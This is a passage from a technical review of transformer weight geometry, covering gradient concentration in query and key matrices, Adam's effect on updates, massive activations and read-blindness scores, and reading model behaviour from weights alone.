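The softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores of one query, so the gradients $\beta_{ij}$ of the loss with respect to the scores satisfy $\sum_j \beta_{ij} = 0$ for every query $i$. If all the stream vectors share a component $c$, its contribution to the gradient of $W_K$ is $\sum_i q_i \big(\sum_j \beta_{ij}\big) c^\top = 0$. No similar cancellation removes $c$ from the gradient of $W_Q$. Large components shared by many tokens can therefore accumulate in $W_Q$ while they cancel in $W_K$.

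This may explain part of the gap in Pythia, but nobody seems to have tested it. The cancellation is also inexact with rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries by a different angle for each key. One could test the idea by subtracting the mean stream vector of each text from the inputs before computing the gradient of $W_Q$. If it is right, the RSF of $W_Q$ should fall towards that of $W_K$.

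Saponati and colleagues study a different asymmetry in the same product. In autoregressive training, where a model predicts each token from the earlier ones, a token contributes to the query side when the model predicts from its position and to the key side when it serves as context. They prove, under assumptions about the embeddings, that this gives $M$ more columns than rows with very large norms. The columns correspond to stream coordinates on the key side. In bidirectional training, where a model fills in missing tokens using context from both sides, each token in a pair takes both roles, so the updates to $M$ are nearly symmetric.

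They checked both predictions on public models. Bidirectionally trained encoders such as BERT and ModernBERT had more symmetric QK products than the autoregressively trained GPT, Llama, Phi and Mistral models, which had stronger column dominance. In 12-layer models trained from scratch, both scores started at zero and the difference emerged during training.

The training objective thus affects the structure of the reading matrices. This is compatible with the stable RSF under SFT, DPO and continued pretraining, because all three use the same causal attention, in which a token cannot attend to later ones. Column dominance also differs from RSF in that it concerns single coordinates rather than principal directions. Together, the two results suggest that updates to the reading matrices depend little on which texts a model learns to prefer, but do depend on which tokens each token can use as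 context.

### From the raw gradient to the Adam step

The outer-product formula describes the raw gradient, but AdamW changes it before applying it. Ruscio and Thompson measured the raw gradients and the Adam steps in the continued-pretraining branch. For $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the raw gradients had an RSF of 10.0 in the input subspace, which corresponds to about 49% of their squared norm. The Adam steps had an RSF of 5.9, or about 29%.

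They also compared these shares with the activations' spectrum. If the input subspace holds half the activations' variance, a gradient that follows the activations exactly should have half its squared norm there. The ratio of the two shares was 1.01 for the raw gradient in the continued-pretraining branch, which is strong evidence for the outer-product explanation. In the SFT and DPO branches it was 0.71. For the Adam step, the ratio fell to 0.64 with continued pretraining and to 0.31 with SFT and DPO.

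A rough calculation shows why Adam reduces the concentration. With a fresh optimiser state, the first step replaces every entry of the gradient by its sign. If the entries are normally distributed with equal variance, the matrix of signs keeps $2/\pi \approx 64\%$ of its squared norm along the original gradient. If the remaining 36% points in random directions, an RSF of 10.0 becomes

$$0.64 \times 10.0 + 0.36 \times 1 \approx 6.7 .$$

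This is close to the measured 5.9, so rescaling each entry separately would account for most of the reduction. The larger reduction with SFT and DPO must have an additional cause, such as greater differences in scale between entries.

Adam does not remove the concentration, however. If only one token contributes to the gradient, the sign of $\delta a^\top$ is the outer product of the signs of $\delta$ and $a$, which still has rank one. *Conda* (2025), which proposes a variant of Adam, reports that the updates of both Adam and gradient descent with momentum are almost low-rank in transformers.

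Noise can also make a gradient concentrated. In *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026) separated gradients into a signal, estimated from large batches, and the remaining noise. The noise often had a few singular values far larger than those of the signal, in directions nearly perpendicular to the signal's main ones. Like the signal, noise is a sum of outer products, so it should also follow the activations. A high RSF in a single gradient therefore shows where an update goes, but doesn't show that the model is learning something there.

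Adam's effect on a single step is also too small to explain the finished alignment updates. In six of the alignment comparisons, Ruscio and Thompson examined a layer two thirds of the way through the network. The input subspace there accounted for 43% to 61% of the activation variance but only 1.6% to 4.0% of the squared norm of the reading updates. The ratio of the second share to the first is 0.03 to 0.08, far below the 0.31 for a single Adam step in the small model. They attribute the shortfall to the optimiser but did not follow it through a full alignment run.

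Another possible cause is that steps cancel over time. The loss is more sensitive to weight changes along directions where activations are large, so steps along those directions may often overshoot and reverse, while smaller steps in other directions add up. Comparing the RSF of single steps with that of their running sum over a full fine-tuning run would test this.

### Tokens that cancel without changing the direction

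The formula for $\mathbb{E}\,\|Gv\|^2$ assumes that the upstream gradients are unrelated to the activations and cancel evenly. Neither assumption is guaranteed. If the two tokens in the example had upstream gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the gradient would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The large component that both inputs share would cancel completely, and the whole gradient would lie along the second stream direction. The activations would be as concentrated as before, but the RSF of the first direction would be zero.

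Ruscio and Thompson ran two tests for such effects in the controlled branches. The shuffled-token test pairs the same upstream gradients and activations at random. For each $W_Q$ and $W_K$ at the layers examined, they permuted the order of the activations, recomputed the sum of outer products and averaged the result over three permutations. Shuffling should remove the concentration if it depends on which activation goes with which upstream gradient, but not if it comes from the activations' spectrum alone.

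The other test measures cancellation directly. Coherence is the norm of the summed gradient divided by the sum of the norms of the tokens' contributions:

$$\frac{\big\|\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top P\big\|_F}{\sum_t \big\|\delta_t a_t^\top P\big\|_F} .$$

The measure equals 1 if all the contributions point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel completely. Ruscio and Thompson computed it inside the input subspace, using the projection $P$, and outside it, using $I - P$. If the contributions cancelled much more inside the subspace than outside it, cancellation would turn the gradient away from the main input directions.

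They conclude that cancellation determines the size of the update but not its direction. Suppose 100 tokens make contributions of equal size with random signs. Their sum is typically 10 times as large as one contribution, whereas it would be 100 times as large if the signs all matched, so the coherence is about 0.1. But cancellation shrinks the sum by the same factor in every stream direction, so the RSF stays the same.

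Ruscio and Thompson measured this cancellation in the attention scores of seven models on English text, code, French and mathematical questions. For each query, they took the key with the highest score and recorded whether the gradient would raise or lower that score. Within a head, 94% to 97% of the signs cancelled over a set of texts. The remaining 3% to 6% was still more than expected by chance in almost every case.

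### Prediction geometry forms early

Writing matrices receive their stream-side structure from the upstream gradients. For next-token prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output scores is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct token. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ carries this error back to the stream. Leaving out the final normalisation, the upstream gradient there is

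$$W_U^\top (p - e_y) = \sum_k \sigma_k \big(u_k \cdot (p - e_y)\big)\, v_k ,$$

where $\sigma_k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the singular values and vectors of $W_U$. If the error is spread evenly over the $u_k$, the gradient is strongest along the $v_k$ with the largest singular values, which span the prediction subspace. Residual connections pass this gradient back to every earlier block, where it mixes with gradients that arrive through the later layers.

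The unembedding also compresses the error, which has one entry per vocabulary token, into the much smaller number of stream dimensions. Godey and Artzi argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) that this harms training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, confirms the compression but does not confirm that it is harmful. In a model with 2.3 million parameters, halving the rank of only the backward signal raised the validation loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the unembedding itself raised it by 0.180. Experiments that shrink the unembedding therefore mostly measure something other than the backward signal. Either way, the compression cannot explain a high RSF, because it limits the upstream gradient to $d$ dimensions, whereas RSF measures the gradient's concentration in 50 of them.

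Ruscio and Thompson followed the writing matrices of Pythia-410M through pretraining and recomputed the prediction subspace at each checkpoint. The overlaps in the next table are mean squared cosines between subspaces, with a chance level of 0.049.

| Step | Overlap of main upstream gradients with prediction subspace | RSF of writing weights in prediction subspace | Overlap of prediction subspace with the initial one |
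|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | not measured | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.078 | 1.05 | 0.721 |
| 1,000 | 0.242 | 2.52 | 0.149 |
| 4,000 | not measured | 2.08 | 0.141 |
| 16,000 | not measured | 1.59 | 0.138 |
| 64,000 | not measured | 1.38 | 0.135 |
| 143,000 | 0.105 | 1.30 | 0.135 |

The RSF of the writing weights peaks at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By then the prediction subspace has almost finished moving, and the upstream gradients overlap with it more than at any other measured step. All three measurements are consistent with the model forming its main prediction directions early and the writing matrices aligning with them at the same time.

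The upstream gradients also explain the size of the peak. At step 1,000, their top 50 directions held 41% of their variance. If that variance is spread evenly over the 50 directions, and the rest evenly over the remaining 974, an overlap of 0.242 gives the gradients an RSF of about 2.5 in the prediction subspace. The same estimate for the final step is about 1.26. Both are close to the values for the weights. The agreement is partly luck, because weights accumulate all earlier updates, but it shows that the gradients are concentrated enough to explain the result.

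The RSF can decline later without the model unlearning anything, because updates in other directions dilute the early component. If the updates after step 1,000 had random directions in the stream and were perpendicular to the existing weights, they would have to add about four times the squared norm that the matrices had at step 1,000 to lower the RSF from 2.52 to 1.30. Weight decay lowers that figure because it also shrinks the early component. Ruscio and Thompson found the same rise and fall when they measured the updates between successive checkpoints, whichever checkpoint supplied the prediction subspace.

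The change probably happens because the model quickly learns the broad patterns that the main prediction directions represent, such as which tokens are common. The remaining errors then concern finer distinctions, and the upstream gradients spread into other directions. The measurement is also limited because the prediction subspace belongs to the end of the network. Earlier blocks may use other directions that later layers translate into predictions, and a low RSF would not rule this out.

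### Other objectives and training methods

The text-embedding model E5-Mistral-7B reverses the usual pattern. It was trained with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that brings the vectors of matching texts together and separates those of other texts. Its writing updates have an RSF of 1.71 in the prediction subspace, while its reading updates have an RSF of 1.28 in the input subspace. For an SFT model with the same Mistral base, the RSF is 1.13 for writing updates and 1.77 for reading updates.

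The first version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper attributed E5-Mistral's writing value to its training on hard negatives, which are non-matching texts that closely resemble the right answer and so give a sharper gradient. Three other contrastive models have writing values of 1.07 to 1.10, so a contrastive loss alone does not produce the exception. One model is not enough to tell whether hard negatives do, and the exception will remain unexplained until someone trains the same base model with and without them.

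The training method can matter as much as the loss. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune cheaply, freezes $W$ and learns an update $BA$ of low rank $r$, where $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero. If $A$ stays near its initial value, the update can respond only to $r$ random input directions. The expected RSF of a reading update is then approximately

$$\frac{r}{d}\, \mathrm{RSF}_{\text{full}} + 1 - \frac{r}{d} ,$$

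where $\mathrm{RSF}_{\text{full}}$ is the value for an update without LoRA. With $r = 32$ and $d = 2560$, a value of 10 falls to 1.11.

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They fine-tuned the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B using LoRA with six different losses. For every pair of losses that didn't include DPO, the top input directions of the updates had an average cosine of at least 0.94. The output directions agreed less, with averages as low as 0.64. These results seem to support the idea that the input side is the same under every objective.

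But all six runs started from the same random $A$. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated the run for one loss with another seed, the top output directions still had a cosine of 0.99, while the cosine of the input directions fell to 0.07. The input directions had therefore agreed mostly because the runs shared an initialisation, which makes LoRA updates a poor test of whether updates to reading matrices follow the activations. When comparing checkpoints such as E5-Mistral-7B with fully fine-tuned models, it is worth first checking whether those checkpoints were trained with LoRA.

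Ruscio and Thompson's comparisons do not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker scores a model's answers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that such training changes a matrix's principal weights, the largest entries of its low-rank approximation, less often than chance would predict, while SFT targets them. In a matrix whose top singular vectors match the main input directions, avoiding the principal weights might lower the reading RSF. Because the two measures differ, testing this would require computing the RSF of these updates directly.

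### Outliers and the growth of writing norms

The two sides of the gradient explain fairly well why updates to $W_Q$ favour the main directions of the activations and why writing matrices align with the prediction directions early. They may also explain the spectral outliers in reading matrices. Many updates along the same few input directions can add up to a large singular value whose right singular vector points along one of them, as Staats and colleagues observed.

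The outer-product formula does not by itself explain why the norms of writing matrices grow with depth. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero number does not change its RSF, so the norms cannot be inferred from RSF values. Larger upstream gradients in one block would not make its matrices grow much faster either, because Adam divides out most of the gradient's size.

The growth could still occur because updates in later blocks have a larger component in the direction of the existing weights, which increases their norm. To check this, one can compute the inner product of each Adam step with the current $W_O$ or $W_{\text{out}}$, divide it by the norm of the matrix and average over many steps. If this average increases from block to block in a model where the norms of these matrices also rise, the gradients are a plausible source of the growth.

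## Checking single coordinates: values that are written but barely read

A reading matrix and a writing matrix can have equal norms and similar spectra but very different weights for one coordinate of the residual stream. In a stream of width 2,048, an average column holds 1/2,048 of a reading matrix's squared norm, so setting it to zero lowers the Frobenius norm by only 0.02%. A difference in one coordinate can still matter if that coordinate holds extreme values.

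*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "massive activations" for values in a few coordinates that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or newline. The values hardly depend on the text, so they act as constant bias terms. They also lead many heads to attend mostly to these tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink.

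Any later layer could in principle cancel these values, yet they last through most of the network. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues propose that reading matrices respond weakly to these coordinates while writing matrices keep adding to them. The layers would then receive little information about how large the values are and could not correct them.

### A score for one coordinate

Column $k$ of a reading matrix $A$ determines how strongly the matrix responds to coordinate $k$. Let $G = A^\top A$. Its diagonal entry $G_{kk}$ is the squared norm of that column, and its trace is the squared Frobenius norm of $A$. The read-blindness score is

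$$b_k = \frac{1}{1 + d\,G_{kk}/\mathrm{tr}(G)} .$$

A column of average squared norm scores 0.5, and a column of zeros scores 1. The score for a writing matrix $W$ uses $G = W W^\top$, whose diagonal holds the squared row norms, so a high score means the matrix can add little to coordinate $k$. For a gated MLP, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sum the $G$ matrices of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$.

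Take a stream with three coordinates and these two matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$ have squared norms of 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 9. The third coordinate scores $1/(1 + 3 \cdot 1/9) = 0.75$, and the other two score 0.43. The rows of $W$ all have a squared norm of 2, so every coordinate scores 0.5 on the writing side. $W$ therefore writes to the third coordinate as strongly as to the others, but $A$ reads it less strongly.

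The word "blindness" overstates a score of 0.75. At that score, the column's norm is $\sqrt{1/b_k - 1} \approx 0.58$ times the root-mean-square column norm. If the stream is $(1, 1, 100)$, the output of $A$ is $(102, 2)$, and nearly all of it still comes from the weakly read third coordinate.

Gain folding matters even more for single coordinates than for whole matrices, because it multiplies $G_{kk}$ by $\gamma_k^2$. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports a gain of 0.69 on the largest coordinate of a 51-million-parameter model, against a median of about 1.25. If all the raw columns had equal norms and all the other gains were 1.25, that gain would give the coordinate a score of 0.77. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define their scores on the weight matrices without the gains, so their figures may miss part of the effect.

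### Scores in four models

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained three models with the Llama architecture and one with the Qwen3 architecture, each for 20,000 steps with a single seed. They count a coordinate as massive if its absolute value ever exceeds five times the median for the same token and layer. Taken literally, this definition would include almost every coordinate, since a normally distributed value exceeds that limit about once in 1,300 tokens. They report only 5 to 10 massive coordinates per model, so they probably used a stricter test.

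For each coordinate, they took the highest score over all layers. They then compared massive coordinates with the rest using the rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 if every massive coordinate scores higher than every non-massive one, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. The next table gives the median score of the massive coordinates, with the correlation in brackets.

| Model | $W_V$ | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ | $W_O$ | $W_{\text{out}}$ |
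|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 135M | 0.70 (0.99) | 0.63 (0.99) | 0.56 (0.29) | 0.66 (0.99) | 0.51 (−0.82) | 0.49 (−0.86) |
| Llama 1.28B | 0.75 (0.99) | 0.65 (0.99) | 0.55 (0.31) | 0.63 (1.00) | 0.51 (−0.61) | 0.49 (−0.64) |
| Llama 2.56B | 0.78 (1.00) | 0.64 (0.99) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.59 (0.99) | 0.49 (−0.59) | 0.49 (−0.46) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.76 (1.00) | 0.66 (0.96) | 0.59 (0.25) | 0.62 (0.99) | 0.51 (−0.15) | 0.49 (−0.88) |

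The separation is almost complete for $W_V$, $W_Q$ and the MLP's reading matrices. The writing matrices have negative correlations, so they tend to have slightly more weight on massive coordinates than on others. The contrast between reading and writing matrices is stronger for more extreme coordinates. Raising the limit in the 1.28B model from 5 to 20 times the median leaves four coordinates, whose median score rises to 0.86 for $W_V$ and falls to 0.42 for $W_O$.

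However, taking the highest score over layers weakens the result, because a coordinate gets a high score if a single layer reads it weakly, even if all the others read it normally. Explaining why a value persists through 20 layers requires the coordinate's score in each of them.

$W_K$ separates the two groups poorly on this score but well on null occupancy, the share of a coordinate's direction that lies in the subspace a matrix maps to almost nothing. For $W_K$, massive coordinates have a median null occupancy of 0.60 to 0.67, and the correlation is 0.84 or higher in every model. Both results can hold at once. If 60% of a coordinate's direction lies in that subspace and the other 40% lies along directions with 2.5 times the average squared singular value, the column's squared norm is almost exactly average. $W_K$ thus responds to massive coordinates with about average strength, but through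 few directions.

### Forcing the reading matrices open

To test whether massive activations depend on any one matrix barely reading their coordinates, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues retrained the 1.28B model three times, with a different constraint each time. In the first run, $W_V$ was a fixed random orthogonal matrix, which reads every coordinate equally. In the second, $W_V$ could learn but had to stay orthogonal. In the third, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ were frozen at orthogonal initial values.

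| Run | Perplexity | Massive coordinates | Largest value | $W_V$ score | $W_Q$ score | $W_K$ score | MLP reading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14.21 | 10 | 2,270 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| $W_V$ frozen | 14.67 | 7 | 2,080 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| $W_V$ trained, kept orthogonal | 14.24 | 10 | 2,120 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ frozen | 13.67 | 11 | 681 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

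Massive activations formed in all three runs, which is causal evidence that they need neither a blind $W_V$ nor blind MLP reading matrices. The scores only partly support Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that blindness moves to other reading matrices when one of them can't develop it. When $W_V$ was kept from becoming blind, $W_Q$ and the MLP matrices stayed about as blind as before. The clearest shift is in $W_K$ when the MLP matrices were frozen. Its score rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and its rank-biserial correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.93.

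No run prevented read-blindness in all the reading matrices at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether massive activations depend on it. The frozen MLP run is also hard to interpret. It cut the largest value by 70%, but freezing the matrices also kept them from learning anything else, including how to produce large values. This run also had the lowest perplexity of the four, which is odd for a model with fewer trainable weights and suggests that the unconstrained run was not well tuned.

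Changing the residual stream has not removed massive activations either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they still formed in a transformer with a second stream that layers can add to but not erase.

### Timing, curvature and the next optimiser step

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made three further measurements related to how the pattern arises and whether training maintains it. None is an intervention, so they are weaker evidence about causes.

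The first is about timing. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took the coordinates that were massive at the end of training and traced them back through 21 checkpoints of the 1.28B model. The MLP's read-blindness separated these coordinates from the others by step 2,300, with a correlation of at least 0.95. The MLP's ability to write very large values to them passed the same threshold only at step 4,500. They acknowledge that this order does not show that read-blindness causes the large values. A noisier measure would also cross the threshold later, even if both changes began together.

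They also measured the curvature of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as some weights move away from their trained values. For $W_V$, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$, curvature was higher in the columns of massive coordinates than in other columns. For $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, it was lower in the rows of massive coordinates than in other rows. They take this as a sign that training actively maintains read-blindness.

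A simpler explanation for the curvature on the reading side is that the coordinate's value is large. Adding a small vector $\epsilon$ to column $k$ changes the matrix's output by $x_k \epsilon$, where $x_k$ is the value of coordinate $k$ in the normalised stream. The second-order effect on the loss grows with $x_k^2$, so a large value is enough to make the column sensitive. This suggests how blindness could arise, since large weights in such a column would amplify the huge value and disturb the layer, but high curvature at the end of training does not show that this happened.

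For the third measurement, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated how one more AdamW step on the trained 1.28B model would change each massive activation if only the block that produces it were updated. The step would increase massive activations at every layer and leave the control coordinates almost unchanged. Most of the predicted increase came from the gradient averages that AdamW had stored, and weight decay partly offset it. The result is a first-order approximation for one step from one checkpoint.

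Training experiments give firmer evidence on weight decay. McClendon and colleagues resumed training their 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near its peak activation size. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The largest coordinate was noisier and levelled off instead of falling. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest value in models with 7 billion parameters was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with a decay of 0.1.

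McClendon and colleagues also found that the peak size of the massive activation scales roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, and that the norm of the weights writing to it grows as the square root of time before the peak. Uncorrelated updates under AdamW would produce both patterns. But they would also give every row of a writing matrix the same norm, so they can't explain why a few coordinates grow so much larger than the rest.

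### Early MLPs as amplifiers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early layers write almost all of the massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second block writes it. Later layers' contributions to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

A gated MLP can do this because it multiplies two readings of the same input. For the tokens concerned, SiLU hardly changes its input, so the MLP's output at coordinate $k$ is approximately

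$$\hat{x}^\top S_k\, \hat{x}, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(U_k + U_k^\top\big), \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{out}}[k,i]\; g_i\, u_i^\top ,$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are neuron $i$'s rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$, written as column vectors. For massive coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ of $S_k$ dominates. Since $\hat{x}$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, the output is then about $\lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the corresponding eigenvector.

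In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' 1.28B model, the median $\lambda_\star$ for massive coordinates has an absolute value of 2.19. With $d = 2048$, an input along the eigenvector would produce a value of about 4,500, while an input in a random direction would produce about 2 on average. The MLP can therefore write a very large value for a few tokens and almost nothing for the others. The first token's input reliably aligns with the eigenvector because the token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply a fixed linear map to it.

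The two accounts are largely compatible, because the amplifier explains how massive activations arise and read-blindness may explain why later layers do not respond to them. An MLP can amplify a coordinate that it barely reads, because other coordinates can trigger the amplification. In the 1.28B model, the ten massive coordinates account for only 3.1% of the squared length of the typical triggering direction.

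Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive coordinates in Llama 2 7B share nearly the same triggering direction. In the 1.28B model, however, the median cosine between these directions was 0.53 for massive coordinates and 0.46 for others, so the directions for massive coordinates were only slightly more alike. This comparison averages over all layers, so it might hide a direction shared only in the layer that creates the massive activations.

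The findings also conflict on whether the massive values persist. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that no later layer reduces them to a normal range, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found late layers that cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign, such as the MLP of block 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. After normalisation, the vector of an affected token consists almost entirely of its massive coordinates, so this MLP must respond to them. Middle layers may therefore barely read these coordinates, but this cannot be true of every layer, which is another reason to plot the score block by block.

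Attention sinks also require some reading of the massive coordinates. A sink token's key comes almost entirely from the few columns of $W_K$ for these coordinates, and the keys of sink tokens occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space. This may be why the columns are of ordinary size but $W_K$ maps the massive coordinates to few directions.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. The largest value was 3,818 with gated MLPs and 3,369 with GELU, but it still reached 688 when each MLP was a single linear layer and 637 when attention layers replaced the MLPs. The amplifier makes massive activations larger, but they can form without it. Normalising each layer's output as well as its input reduced the largest value to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. These causal results show that a model can predict text equally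 well with far smaller values.

### Acting through normalisation

A coordinate can have a large effect even if no reading matrix responds to it, because normalisation divides the whole vector by its size. Suppose 2,047 coordinates have a root-mean-square value of 1 and one coordinate has a value of 100. RMSNorm divides everything by 2.43, so the other coordinates shrink to 41% of their size. If the large coordinate then has a gain of 0.004, its value falls to 0.16.

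The gain in this example comes from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which reports it for coordinate 304 of a model with 24.6 billion parameters, where most gains were close to 1. That coordinate is large at nearly all tokens, not just the first. After the gains are folded in, all the reading matrices have very small weights for it, even if their raw columns look ordinary.

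Qiu and colleagues argue that models use such coordinates to rescale the others. When they limited all stream values to 100 in a standard 2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. A high read-blindness score is therefore no reason to delete a coordinate. However, the need for outliers depends on the architecture. In a model that already had gated attention, adding a learned gate after each normalisation layer cut the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006.

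### Outlier coordinates in public models

Dewage and colleagues also checked models that others had trained. In each attention matrix, they flagged the stream coordinates whose column norm (for $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$) or row norm (for $W_O$) was more than four standard deviations above the mean. The next table shows the number of blocks in which they flagged each of four coordinates.

| Model | Coordinate | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_V$ | $W_O$ |
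|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (32 blocks) | 2533 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (32 blocks) | 1512 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (32 blocks) | 4055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| BERT-base (12 blocks) | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Coordinates 1512, 4055 and 308 fit the pattern of strong writing without strong reading. But the method flags only large norms, so an unflagged column may have an ordinary norm and still read its coordinate.

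Coordinate 2533 is one of the two that carry massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B, and its $W_Q$ column is unusually large in every block. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite for $W_Q$ in their own models. Folding in the gains might resolve the conflict, because Dewage and colleagues analysed the raw matrices, and a small enough gain would make the folded column small. Until someone does this and recomputes the score for this coordinate, it is uncertain whether Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' result for $W_Q$ extends to large public models.

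### Why single coordinates matter at all

Massive activations sit in single coordinates, so something in training must favour the axes. Otherwise, since the stream has almost no preferred axes, one would expect a large feature to point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all coordinates.

Adam is the main suspected cause, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, which makes its steps depend on the axes. Its first step keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a gradient of $(1, 0)$ gives a step of length 1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ and gives a step of length 1.41. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases. McClendon and colleagues found that this rescaling also helps sustain large coordinates. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient pushed the weights that write to these coordinates outward only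 about a hundredth as strongly as weight decay pulled them inward, but after Adam's rescaling the outward push was stronger.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested other explanations on models with about 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is about 3 if the features have no preferred axes and higher if a few coordinates hold extreme values. Kurtosis stayed high when they gave each normalisation layer a single gain for all coordinates. They then inserted the same fixed random rotation wherever a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. The extreme values disappeared from the stream's own coordinates but appeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers computed. When they used a different rotation at each point, the extreme values almost vanished and the model performed just as well. Extreme values therefore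 form along the axes that the layers' weights share, which is evidence, but not proof, that the optimiser plays a role.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, used different optimisers to train GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, a single gain per normalisation layer and a softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70.5 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, rescales each gradient entry separately, and 5.0 with gradient descent with momentum. Their own optimiser, OrthoAdam, applies Adam's rule to randomly rotated gradients. It reduced kurtosis to 3.0, with a perplexity of 26.8 compared with 26.6 for Adam.

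This is good causal evidence that Adam's separate rescaling favours particular coordinates, but other factors also contribute. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis rose to 381 when each coordinate had a separate gain, and to 323 with a single gain and the ordinary softmax. The second result is harder to explain because softmax favours no stream coordinate.

In a model trained with a different optimiser, the extreme values may lie along a direction that is not a coordinate axis. One can then replace $G_{kk}$ in the score with $v^\top G v$, where $v$ is the unit vector along which the first token's stream is largest. The new score tests whether the model writes along $v$ more strongly than it reads, and it equals the original score when $v$ is a coordinate axis.

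## Interpreting one model from its weights

Researchers can learn a good deal about what a model's heads and neurons do from a single checkpoint, without running the model on any text. They can look up the tokens that correspond to a matrix's main directions, or multiply a writing matrix by a later reading matrix to see whether the two connect. Either way, the differences between reading and writing matrices affect what to compute and how far to trust the result.

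### Projecting singular vectors onto tokens

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ normally scores tokens from the final stream vector, but one can apply it to any stream direction $v$. The entries of $W_U v$ rank the vocabulary, and the top tokens often share a theme. In a pre-norm model, $W_U$ should include the gain of the final normalisation layer.

The vector has to come from the side of the matrix that connects to the residual stream, so it is a left singular vector for a writing matrix and a right singular vector for a reading matrix. The resulting word lists also mean different things. If a direction of $W_{\text{out}}$ yields animal words, the layer can directly raise or lower the scores of those words, leaving aside what later layers do. The same list from $W_{\text{in}}$ means that some neurons respond when the stream already points towards animal words, though they may then promote something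 else.

The left and right singular vectors of an OV product are both directions in the residual stream. The head reads along the right singular vectors and writes along the left ones, so projecting each pair onto the vocabulary gives two lists of words. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so their signs are arbitrary and one has to project both $v$ and $-v$. In one head of GPT-2 medium, the same direction gives words for fire with one sign and words for ice with the other.

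The best-known results date from 2022 and come mostly from GPT-2 medium. In its later blocks, about 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors give lists of tokens with a clear theme. One head in block 22 has separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first singular vector is usually an exception, and its list contains only the most common or the rarest tokens. Lists from random matrices have no themes. Deleting a singular vector changes the scores of the tokens on its list more than those of unrelated tokens, which is causal evidence that the lists describe something the model uses.

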